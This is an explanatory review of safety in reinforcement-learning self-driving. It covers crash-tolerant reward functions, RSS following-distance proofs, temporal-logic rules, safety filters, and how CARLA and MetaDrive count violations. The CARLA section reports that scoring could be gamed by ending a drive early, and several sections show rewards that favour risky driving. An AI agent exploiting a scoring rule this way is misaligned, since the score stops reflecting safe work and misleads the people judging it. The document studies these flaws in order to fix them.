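Knox and colleagues checked whether the reward functions rank outcomes as people would by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate the total reward in both cases for nine of the ten papers; in the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive with the crash a higher total than the parked car.

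The reward in the original CARLA paper shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for moving entirely into the other lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate 1,003 points for a completed drive, 501 for one that ends in a crash halfway, and 0 for staying parked.

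One of the seven rewards came from the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards. A completed drive earned the most under all nine rewards, so training did discourage crashes. In the CARLA example, though, nearly all of the deterrent is the progress the car forfeits. It forfeits 500 points by crashing halfway but only 1 by crashing one metre before the destination.

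### The crash rate that a reward tolerates

The two remaining reward functions ranked the drives correctly, but a correct ranking can still tolerate a great deal of risk. Let S be the total for a successful drive, P the total for staying parked and C the total for a drive that crashes halfway, with C below P and P below S. If a fraction p of drives crash, the average total for driving is (1 − p)S + pC. Setting this equal to P gives the *indifference point*, the crash probability at which driving and parking are worth the same:

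$$p^*=\frac{S-P}{S-C}$$

Below p\*, the reward favours driving. At that point there are (1 − p\*)/p\* successful drives for every crash, plus the half drive that ended in it. On a route of length L, the distance per crash is therefore

$$L\left(\frac{1-p^*}{p^*}+\frac12\right)$$

Knox and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the probability of success. They applied it, for example, to a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing junctions. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and it gains 1 point for getting across. If a 20-metre crossing takes four seconds, a successful crossing scores 0.8 (S) and a crash scores −10.1 (C). A car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1. The indifference point is therefore a crash probability of 1.8/10.9, or about 0.17, so driving scores better on average than waiting even if one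 crossing in seven ends in a crash. At the indifference point, the car crashes about once every 0.11 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine rewards came from *LeTS-Drive*, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, and it tolerated a crash every 1.02 kilometres. (The appendix gives −515.71 as the total for the crash. This looks like a misprint, because the reward formula gives about −2,342, and that value reproduces the published result.)

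For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per crash. They multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Even under the *LeTS-Drive* reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable.

These figures depend on debatable choices. The teenager's kilometres are mostly on ordinary roads and the crashes are ones that the police recorded, whereas *LeTS-Drive* covers 40-metre drives among pedestrians and counts any collision. The score for parking also depends on how long the car sits losing points. With the 60-second limit that Isele and colleagues used at junctions with blocked views, P falls to −3 and the tolerated crash probability doubles to 35 per cent. Knox and colleagues also assumed near-perfect driving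 up to the crash, which raises the totals for driving and makes the rewards look more lenient. However, these choices seem unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

An indifference point describes the reward function, not the policy trained on it. A policy may crash far less often than the rate at the indifference point, because avoiding a crash still yields more reward than having one. The indifference point matters most when the safer choice is to give up the trip.

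### A reward from 2025 with a separate limit on risk

The same calculation works for a more recent design. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, give 25 points for reaching the destination. They deduct 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car gets 0. If only these terms counted, the indifference point for collisions with vehicles would be

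$$p^*=\frac{25-0}{25-(-10)}\approx 0.71$$

Under the reward function, driving would score higher than not driving until about 71 per cent of trips ended in a collision with another vehicle. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the threshold is 62.5 per cent.

The reward also includes terms for speed and progress, which make it more lenient towards crashes. A car at its desired speed earns 0.7 points per planning step from the speed term alone. If a planning step lasts 0.1 seconds, as a simulator step does, that is 7 points a second, enough to offset the penalty for hitting another vehicle in about 1.5 seconds. Without discounting, a smooth 20-second trip earns 165 points and one that crashes halfway earns 60. Both score higher than staying parked, so the formula no longer applies, and the reward favours driving even if every trip crashes halfway.

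However, Li and Okhrin enforce safety by limiting a separate cost with a Lagrange multiplier rather than through the reward, so the cost limit alone determines how much risk is tolerated. For each nearby road user, they estimate the probability of a collision and multiply it by the expected harm, which rises with impact speed and is greater for the lighter party. The cost combines the average of these risks, the differences between them, and the worst possible harm, however unlikely. They tried limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. Because the cost mixes three quantities, nobody can translate these limits directly into crash rates.

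Li and Okhrin trained the policies on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's public recordings and tested them on 75 others. Without a limit on risk, the average risk to other road users was 0.398 on their scale. With the strictest limit, it was 0.071, and the risk to the car itself fell from 0.082 to 0.029. Limiting only the car's own risk also reduced the risk to others, to 0.099.

The constraint accounts for only part of the improvement. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so the full method shows the network the most informative ones more often during training. Without this repetition, the constrained policy had a risk to others of 0.165 at the strictest limit, no better than the 0.158 of a policy whose reward included the cost as a fixed penalty. The risk score is also calculated with the same formula whose value the policy learned to keep low. Li and Okhrin describe two scenes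 in which the policy without a cost collided and the full method did not, but they give no overall collision or arrival rates.

### Why designers keep penalties mild

All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This can fit the reward to one training method and one set of test scenes, and the reward's effects with other methods or scenes are unknown. It also biases comparisons between training methods, because the designer has adjusted the reward to suit one of them. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping rewards that the designer keeps separate, and when watching the policy changes the designer's mind about what counts as a good drive.

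Tuning of this kind tends to keep crash penalties low, which is reasonable because a high penalty can stop a policy from learning to drive. If a policy crashes often early in training and each crash carries a large penalty, its best option is to stay still, so it never gets the practice it needs. In the junction example, a policy that crashes in half of its crossings averages −4.65, while waiting scores −1. Driving is better than waiting for this policy only if the crash penalty is below about 2.7. For the finished policy to meet the drunk teenager's standard of roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about 180,000.

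Knox and colleagues reply that these are two separate problems. The acceptable level of risk is part of the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. A designer who needs to protect an inexperienced policy can start from one that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the designer can fix the true penalty in advance, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. The smaller penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the final policy is trained with the true one.

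This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave a demonstration to future work. The last stage of training would also use the full penalty, and so would have the extreme variance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived for rare crashes. With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer sets the cost limit instead of a final penalty.

To set the true penalty, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at 11.6 million dollars. If a completed trip is worth 20 dollars and a parked car nothing, the reward favors driving over staying parked when the probability of a fatal crash is below about 1.7 in a million trips, counting one death per crash and no other costs. Stating both values in dollars lets people see and dispute them.

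### Whether practice has changed

Later reviews found much the same designs. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a fixed, hand-picked collision penalty as the simplest way to represent safety and cites more than ten papers that use one. Such a penalty is the same for a bump at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Most of the reviewed papers simply add the reward terms together, and others weight them by hand. Papers from 2022 and 2023 appear in both groups. The review is not fully independent evidence, since at least seven of its papers are also among the 19 that Knox and colleagues examined.

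Abouelazm and colleagues did find more informative safety terms, including penalties for near-collisions and for a low time to collision. One paper they reviewed ranks its objectives by importance instead of weighting them. But they found no systematic way to validate a reward function apart from the eight checks, which people have to carry out by hand. They consider at least one check impractical to do this way, because nobody can work through all the situations in which a reward might encourage bad driving.

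Delavari and colleagues' 2025 survey lists collision penalties, speed terms and deviation from the lane centre among the most common parts of a reward. The last counts as reward shaping by Knox and colleagues' standard. Some designs also reward a safe time gap to the car ahead or penalize near misses with pedestrians. Neither review calculates the crash rates that the rewards it covers would tolerate, so it is unclear whether typical penalties have become stricter since 2021.

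## Driving rules with proofs and the filters that enforce them

Rewards and cost limits influence what a policy learns, but neither forbids a specific action at a given moment. An engineer can instead write a driving rule as a formula, prove that a car obeying it will not crash under stated assumptions, and add a filter to enforce it. The proof covers the rule and the filter, so nobody has to analyse the neural network.

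### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A year after they proposed keeping hard constraints outside the learned part of a policy, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS turns five rules into formulas:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
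2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on having priority if another driver fails to give way.
4. Take extra care where people or vehicles may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever this is possible without causing a different one.

A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash and should be able to make up for ordinary mistakes by others, but no car on a public road can be guaranteed to avoid every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway. If one of them swerves into the car, it has nowhere to go, and the only way to rule this out is to leave the car parked. The researchers therefore borrow the *duty of care* from tort law, the part of the law that deals with harm to others. Under this duty, drivers must take reasonable care and may assume that other people will behave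 within reasonable limits.

The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and at worst it is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the two cars still do not touch:

$$d_{\min}=\max\Big(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big)$$

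Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third term is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

For example, let both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s². A response time of half a second gives

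$$d_{\min}=10+0.4+57.8-25\approx 43\ \text{m}$$

and a response time of one second gives

$$d_{\min}=20+1.5+66.1-25\approx 63\ \text{m}$$

RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, and it requires a small margin between them at the end. With a response time of half a second, a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and a sideways braking rate of 0.8 m/s², a car drifting at 0.5 m/s towards a neighbour that is holding its line needs about half a metre plus the margin.

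A situation is *dangerous* when two cars are closer than both minimum distances at once. Unlike time to collision, this test flags a car that follows 2 metres behind another at the same speed. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes how testers can use the margin in the RSS formulas as a safety score. Some testers also use RSS to search for failures in simulation.

The *proper response* to a dangerous situation depends on which distance became too short last. If the gap to the car ahead shrinks below the minimum, the rear car may do anything within the assumed acceleration limit for ρ seconds, then must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. If two cars side by side get too close, both must stop moving sideways. If the other driver fails to respond properly, the fifth rule requires the car to brake or swerve if it can do so while still responding properly to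 everyone else. At a merge, a car without priority may pull in as long as the car on the main road could still stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this crucial in dense traffic.

The proof shows by induction that there would be no collisions if every driver complied. A car starts in a situation that is not dangerous. Before it can hit the car ahead, the gap must first shrink to the minimum, which the formula makes long enough for the proper response. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting the car ahead, and the argument repeats from there. On a road with parallel lanes, the car can work out its response to each neighbour separately because these responses never contradict one another.

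Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining software and physical motion. They covered two cars travelling in the same direction and two approaching head-on. They also proved that the minimum distance cannot be any shorter, because if the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a collision. They left the sideways rules to future work, and their model of motion omits tyre friction.

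### The parameters set the level of safety

The proof holds for any parameter values, so it does not establish which values are realistic. In the example above, an extra half-second of response time adds 19 metres to the minimum gap. With the shorter response time, the gap is 43 metres. It falls to 24 metres if the car's own braking is raised from 4 to 6 m/s², and rises to 48 metres if the lead car is assumed to be able to brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8. Hasuo quotes a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s² from a calibration study, which give a gap of 34 metres at the same speed.

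Suppose the rear car keeps the 43-metre gap, but the lead car brakes at 10 m/s². If everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. If the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of the required 4, it stops with more than 6 metres to spare. The worst-case assumptions leave some slack in ordinary cases, but estimating how much requires knowing how people and cars actually brake.

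Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing the parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A designer who assumes no limit on how hard the lead car can brake has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which disrupts normal traffic. They want regulation to set reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

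Developers can measure their own vehicle's response time, but measurements do not guarantee a maximum. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, placed a dummy object in front of a simulated car and timed the car's reaction over 500 runs. The 99th-percentile response time was 0.319 seconds when all the software ran in the car and 0.450 seconds when a nearby server planned the path and sent it over a wireless link. With the other values from the example, these times require gaps of 36 and 41 metres.

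At ten cycles a second, the software exceeds its 99th-percentile response time about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle comes a tenth of a second later and is very likely to be fast enough, but the RSS proof requires an upper limit on response time. They also note that dense traffic can slow such software, so the slow cycles may come when a quick response matters most.

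The IEEE 2846 standard concerns the assumptions behind safety models such as RSS. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it lists a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers have to consider in their models. It also includes methods to help check whether a model considers them. For the following distance, for instance, a developer has to consider how hard the car ahead might brake, but two developers could both follow the standard and still keep different distances. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions in each scenario, updating them as the scenario unfolds, and validating the choice.

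### Traffic rules in temporal logic

RSS deals with collisions, but traffic law also contains exceptions, time limits and rules about who goes first. *Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about how a situation develops over time. A rule on following distance could read:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{ahead}(j)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in}(j)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{gap}(j)\ge d_{\min}\Big)$$

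G means "at every moment", and O with the subscript [0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "if ... then". The formula requires the gap to car j to be at least the RSS distance whenever car j is ahead in the same lane and has not cut in during the last three seconds.

The exception makes it possible to comply. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of another, both travel at 20 m/s, and the front car keeps its speed. The car behind responds after half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². One second later, its speed is 16 m/s and the gap is 22 metres. The RSS distance at that speed is 21.7 metres, so the car complies again 1.5 seconds after the cut-in.

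However, the rule places no requirement on the following car during the three seconds. If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² immediately after cutting in, a following car that responds after half a second and brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it. Proving that a car obeys this rule therefore does not prove that it avoids collisions, and the designer needs another rule for those seconds.

Someone also has to define every term. For "cutting in", for example, they must decide how far a car has to cross the lane marking before it counts. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, calls this work tedious. If the definition of safety is too imprecise, a filter may be able to verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at a junction. Krasowski applies temporal logic mainly to the traffic rules for ships at sea.

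### Rulebooks for rules that conflict

Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane, and the law forbids crossing the solid center line. A car that always obeys the law stays behind the truck until the truck moves. A *rulebook* instead ranks the rules and measures how badly each plan breaks them. To choose between two plans, the car compares them on the highest-ranked rule and moves on to the next rule only if they tie.

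| Plan | Collision | Clearance from oncoming traffic | Delay beyond one minute | Time over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | none | sufficient | 9 minutes | none |
| Pass once the road is clear | none | sufficient | none | 4 seconds |
| Pass at once, close to an oncoming car | none | 3 metres too little | none | 4 seconds |

If the rules are ranked in column order, the car passes once the road is clear, but if not crossing the solid line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits. Under either ranking, the car won't pass too close to the oncoming car to save time, whereas a weighted sum could allow that if it saved enough time.

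A strict ranking can also give poor results, because the slightest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If the sensors underestimate the clearance by ten centimetres, the car may wait unnecessarily. Designers can add tolerances or leave some rules unranked, but then there may be no way to rank one plan above another. A rulebook determines which rule to break when rules conflict, but it doesn't prove that the car will avoid collisions, because the planner still has to predict correctly whether the road will stay clear.

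### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Krasowski distinguishes two ways to verify a learned policy. Offline verification checks the policy in every situation it could encounter, which is infeasible for a car in traffic, and must be repeated whenever the policy changes. Online verification uses a filter that checks only the current situation at each step.

The filter needs a model that determines which actions are safe. No method can prove safety without one, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey reprinted in Krasowski's thesis. The survey groups the methods by how they handle unsafe actions.

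For example, one car follows another at a distance of 40 metres, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car's policy makes a decision every half-second. An action passes the test if the rear car can still avoid a collision by braking at 4 m/s² after that half-second, even if the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s² at the start of it. This limits the rear car's acceleration to about 1.9 m/s², so if the policy outputs 3 m/s², the action fails the test.

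- *Masking* removes unsafe options before the policy chooses. If the options are to brake at 4 m/s², hold the speed, or accelerate at 1 or 3 m/s², the policy chooses among the first three.
- *Replacement* lets the policy choose and swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, such as braking at 4 m/s².
- *Projection* swaps it for the nearest safe action, which here is to accelerate at 1.9 m/s².

With the same test, all three methods guarantee that the car will not hit the lead car if the measured positions and speeds are correct, the car moves as the model predicts, and the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². They differ in how much they change the policy's actions. Replacement can turn a slightly excessive acceleration into firm braking, while projection makes the smallest change that passes the test.

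The guarantee also requires that a safe action exists. If the cars are travelling at 20 m/s and are less than 25 metres apart, even braking immediately at 4 m/s² is not enough to guarantee safety. The filter keeps the car from creating a gap this short, but another driver can create one by cutting in.

Hasuo describes a form of replacement called the *simplex architecture*. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, drives as long as an RSS condition holds. Just before the condition fails, a switch hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. The proof covers only the switch and the simple controller. But engineers must write and prove RSS rules for one type of scenario at a time, and in a scenario without a rule, the complex controller drives with no guarantee.

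In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) used masking to train a car to turn at a junction without traffic signals. The policy could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. For each approaching vehicle, the mask assumed a constant speed and a zone of uncertainty that grew over time. It removed any option that would take the car into such a zone, but always allowed waiting. Because the mask handled collision avoidance, the reward needed no crash penalty. In one version, the policy earned 1 point for getting across and lost 0.1 for every time step in which another car was braking. Isele and colleagues report that the policies learned in simulation without any collisions.

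Their guarantee is only probabilistic, and it assumes that other drivers are not trying to cause a crash. In their worked example, a vehicle would have to deviate by about 7.7 standard deviations of random error to leave its zone. Their formula limits the probability of this to

$$\frac{1}{2\times 7.7^2}\approx 0.8\%$$

for each vehicle, or about 3.4 per cent with four vehicles. The factor of 2 also relies on errors in both directions being equally likely. The true probability may be much lower, but the proof does not support a claim such as one crash per million kilometres.

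### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is a number computed from the present state. It is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. For a car following another, h can be the distance between the points where the two cars would come to a stop:

$$h=\text{gap}+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}-\frac{v_r^2}{2b_r}$$

The filter accepts only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

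where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The car may approach the boundary, but it has to do so more and more slowly. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so it stays positive if it starts positive. Together with a positive gap at the start, this rules out a collision with the lead car.

If the lead car is braking at b_f, the condition limits the rear car's acceleration to

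$$a\ \le\ b_r\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v_r}-1\Big)$$

At the boundary, where h is zero, the car has to brake at b_r. In the example with the 40-metre gap, h is 15 metres. With α = 1 per second, the car has to brake at 1 m/s² or harder. With α = 2, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The filter usually replaces the policy's choice with the nearest acceleration within the limit.

The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer acts in steps. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for a half-second step while the lead car brakes hard, it will stop about 0.4 metres past the lead car's stopping point. Engineers need shorter steps or an extra margin to prevent this. The proof also assumes accurate measurements, a correct model of the car's motion, a limit on the lead car's braking, and a function h that always leaves some action available.

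In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) use a related function as a training cost rather than a filter, in a simulated highway scenario. Their safety index combines the distance to another vehicle with the relative speed. The policy incurs a cost if the car leaves a safe state, or if the index does not fall while the car is in an unsafe one. They do not prove that the index keeps the car in the safe region, and a learned Lagrange multiplier enforces the cost, so the policy has no guarantee like the one above.

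### Reachability analysis with a fail-safe manoeuvre

*Reachability analysis* computes all the positions that a road user could occupy at each future moment, given limits on speed and acceleration. Suppose a car is about to turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle that is 60 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 15 m/s. The vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², so after three seconds it will have moved between 14 and 58.5 metres. If the turn takes three seconds, the car clears the crossing point while the vehicle is still at least 1.5 metres away from it. If the designer instead assumes an acceleration of up to 4 m/s², the vehicle could cover 63 metres, and the filter rejects the turn.

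The filter checks each action together with a *fail-safe manoeuvre* that could follow it, such as braking to a standstill. If the car's possible positions never overlap with those of other road users, the car carries out the action and keeps the manoeuvre in reserve. If the next check fails, the car carries out the reserved manoeuvre, which has already been checked, so a car that starts with a safe manoeuvre always has one.

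This guarantee covers every movement within the assumed limits, so the filter does not need to predict other drivers' intentions. It requires a model that covers everything the car might do, and either sensors that detect every road user or a designer who allows for hidden ones. The guarantee usually ends when the car has stopped, because another driver can still run into it.

The sets of possible positions grow quickly, so the filter may reject manoeuvres that most drivers consider safe. In Krasowski's illustration of the different kinds of guarantee, the car with a hard guarantee slows down to let an obstacle pass and reaches its goal last.

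### Policies trained behind a filter

Filters can greatly reduce collisions during training. *ShieldNN* (2020) compared two policies that learned to drive among randomly placed obstacles, one with a filter and one without. The collision rate without the filter fell from 80 to 47 per cent during training. With the filter, it was almost zero, but that rate is for the policy and filter combined.

Filtering doesn't necessarily slow learning. Krasowski reports that policies trained with a filter typically learned about as fast as policies that received safety information only through the reward, or faster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster learning and higher rewards for a drifting car. At first, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed far enough from its path to end episodes early. Later, the policy chose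 smoother paths and the filter intervened less.

Fewer interventions do not show that the policy could drive safely without the filter. The filter prevents reckless choices from causing crashes, so training may do little to discourage them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy can come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. According to the paper, this is not a problem if the filter stays on after training, and changes to the training can reduce the dependence. Designers can, for example, deduct reward whenever the filter corrects the policy. They can measure the dependence by switching the filter off in simulation.

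*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses the worry that a filter limits how well a policy can eventually perform. The policy trains with the filter on but gets no information about it, and the same filter stays on after release. The paper proves that, given unlimited training, this policy performs as well as one trained to account for the constraints.

The theorem covers the policy and the filter together, so it holds even if the policy depends completely on the filter. It also requires the same filter in training and on the road, so it no longer applies if an update makes the filter stricter or a fault disables it.

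### Objections and replies

One objection is that provable distances are too long for real traffic. At 72 km/h, gaps of 43 and 63 metres correspond to 2.2 and 3.1 seconds. Other drivers may move into such a gap, and the car then has to drop back again. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) replies that a car doesn't have to allow for the vehicle ahead braking as hard as a racing car. Developers can adjust the parameters to what people in a given place consider safe driving. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, so he was not a neutral judge of RSS.

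Strauss and Mitsch proved that the RSS distance is the shortest possible under its assumptions, so a designer can shorten it only by expecting gentler braking from others, relying on a faster response or harder braking from the car itself, or allowing other ways of avoiding a crash. Hasuo cites a rule that needs a shorter gap because it permits swerving as well as braking, but this helps only when there is free space to swerve into.

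Perception errors are a more serious problem, because the proofs assume the measured positions and speeds are correct. If the sensors overestimate the lead car's speed by 1 m/s in the first example, the formula gives a following distance about 2.6 metres too short. Designers can add a margin for errors of this size, but no margin helps if the sensors miss the lead car.

Weast replies that a sensing error matters only if it stops the car from responding properly, so missing an object 50 metres off the road does not count. He also proposes two independent sensing systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. If each has one relevant failure in 10,000 hours, he calculates that they would fail together once in 100 million hours.

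This calculation depends on the two systems failing independently, but heavy rain, for instance, can affect cameras and lidar at the same time. If one in a hundred failures of one system coincides with a failure of the other, both fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. Developers therefore have to measure how often the systems fail together, which is hard because such failures are rare.

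Other drivers may also exceed the assumed limits. For these cases, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' fifth rule requires the car to avoid a crash if it can, even when someone else created the danger. The car plans its escape by assuming that the other vehicle will continue its present motion, so another sudden change by that driver can still lead to a collision.

Hasuo accepts that RSS will not eliminate all crashes, but argues that it can still help establish who is liable. A car that has followed the rules is not responsible for the crash. This may help courts and manufacturers, but it does not reduce the harm to the people involved. How many crashes remain depends on how often other drivers exceed the limits, which developers can learn only from real traffic data.

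## How violations are counted

However a team trains or filters a policy, its test results are based on counts of violations, which depend on rules that someone chose. In a hypothetical 10-kilometre drive at 36 km/h, the test car slows for a queue after 2 kilometres, and another car hits it from behind and stays in contact for half a second. After 5 kilometres the test car runs a red light. After 8 kilometres it leaves its lane and drives on the verge for three seconds.

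Counting events gives three violations. Counting collisions gives one, and counting only collisions that the car caused gives none. A program that checks ten times a second for contact or driving off the road counts 35. A paper could report any of these numbers as "violations".

### Time steps or events

Constrained reinforcement learning needs a cost at every time step, so simulators built for it count the steps in which a violation occurs. MetaDrive is an open-source driving simulator with a safety environment that places obstacles among moving traffic. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a step has a cost of 1 if the car is off the road, in contact with another vehicle, or in contact with an object such as a traffic cone. The cost is still 1 if several of these happen in the same step. By default, a step lasts 0.1 seconds. The cost does not depend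 on who caused a crash, and running a red light adds no cost.

In the invented drive, the collision counts as 5 steps and driving on the verge counts as 30. Counting steps measures how long a violation lasts, which may have little to do with how bad it is. Scraping along a barrier for two seconds counts as 20 steps, while a violent impact that throws two cars apart within a tenth of a second counts as 1.

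Small details of the code also affect the count. The documentation lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the function it shows for the standard environment has no line that adds this cost. An example in MetaDrive's *Environments* sets the cost of hitting a cone to −5, so a training method that keeps the total cost below a limit would count that crash as lowering the total.

If costs are not discounted, the cost limit of 0.1 in most of Zhang and colleagues' MetaDrive tests allows a half-second bump in one episode in 50, or three seconds on the verge in one episode in 300.

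The count also depends on when an episode ends. MetaDrive's standard environment stops at the first crash. Its safety environment lets the car drive on, because frequent interruptions make training too hard. Zhang and colleagues used a method whose formula assumed that the first cost ends the episode, but they let episodes continue because their policies could not learn to drive otherwise. The safety environment lets the car continue only after crashes, so leaving the road apparently still ends an episode. In that case, the invented drive would stop after 8 kilometres with a cost of 6 instead of 35.

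Suppose a policy crashes at random, once every 2 kilometres on average, and a tester runs it on 100 routes of 10 kilometres. If the car drives on after each crash, it crashes about 500 times, or five times per route. If a crash ends the route, it crashes about 99 times, or about once per route. The rate is 0.5 crashes per kilometre driven in both cases. But in the second case the car covers only about 200 of the 1,000 kilometres, and the later parts of the routes go almost untested.

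### CARLA's penalty formula

The CARLA simulator has a public leaderboard that ranks driving programs on fixed routes. It counts events and weights them by type. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is the coefficient for that type. The older rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, instead multiply the score by a fixed factor each time an infraction happens.

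| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | P in 2.1 after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse because 0.70 is the value for a red light in 2.0 and for a vehicle collision in 2.1. The sample result on the 2.1 page fits neither version, since it shows a factor of 0.8 for one red light. A single infraction has almost the same effect in both versions, but repeated infractions lower the score less in 2.1. Five vehicle collisions leave 8 per cent of the score in 2.0 and 22 per cent in 2.1.

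Version 2.1 also has coefficients of 0.40 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that is stuck in a scenario for four minutes gets a coefficient of 0.40, and one that drives much more slowly than the traffic gets up to 0.40 for each quarter of the route. Distance driven off the road earns no credit.

For the made-up drive, P is 1/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or 0.476. The car spent 30 of its 10,000 metres on the verge, so it scores about 47.5 out of 100, compared with about 42 under the old rules. The published criteria contain no exception for collisions in which someone else hits the car.

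CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants had found they could score higher by ending a drive early. Suppose a car would hit six vehicles, evenly spaced along its route. Under the old rules, the car scores 100 × 0.6⁶, or 4.7, for finishing the route, but 12.0 for stopping after a third of it, with two collisions. Under the new rules, it scores 19.2 for finishing and 13.9 for stopping at the same point. CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

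Stopping can still give a higher score when the danger is concentrated in one part of the route. A car that has completed 90 per cent of its route without an infraction scores 90 if it stops there. If it continues, it scores 100, or 58.8 if it hits a vehicle. Stopping therefore gives a higher average score whenever the collision risk exceeds about 24 per cent.

The formula does not adjust for distance either. Suppose a policy hits vehicles at random, on average once every 5 kilometres, and otherwise drives perfectly. Its average score is about 92 on one-kilometre routes and about 50 on ten-kilometre routes. CARLA also publishes the number of infractions per kilometre, which is the same in both cases.

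One crash can lower the score more than once. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, logged the infractions of a leading driving program on CARLA's routes. Most were collisions, and many of the timeouts and blocked cars resulted directly from an earlier collision. Under the current formula, a vehicle collision followed by a timeout gives the same P as a vehicle collision and a separate red-light violation. If the car then stays blocked for three minutes, the route ends and the car also loses credit for the remaining distance.

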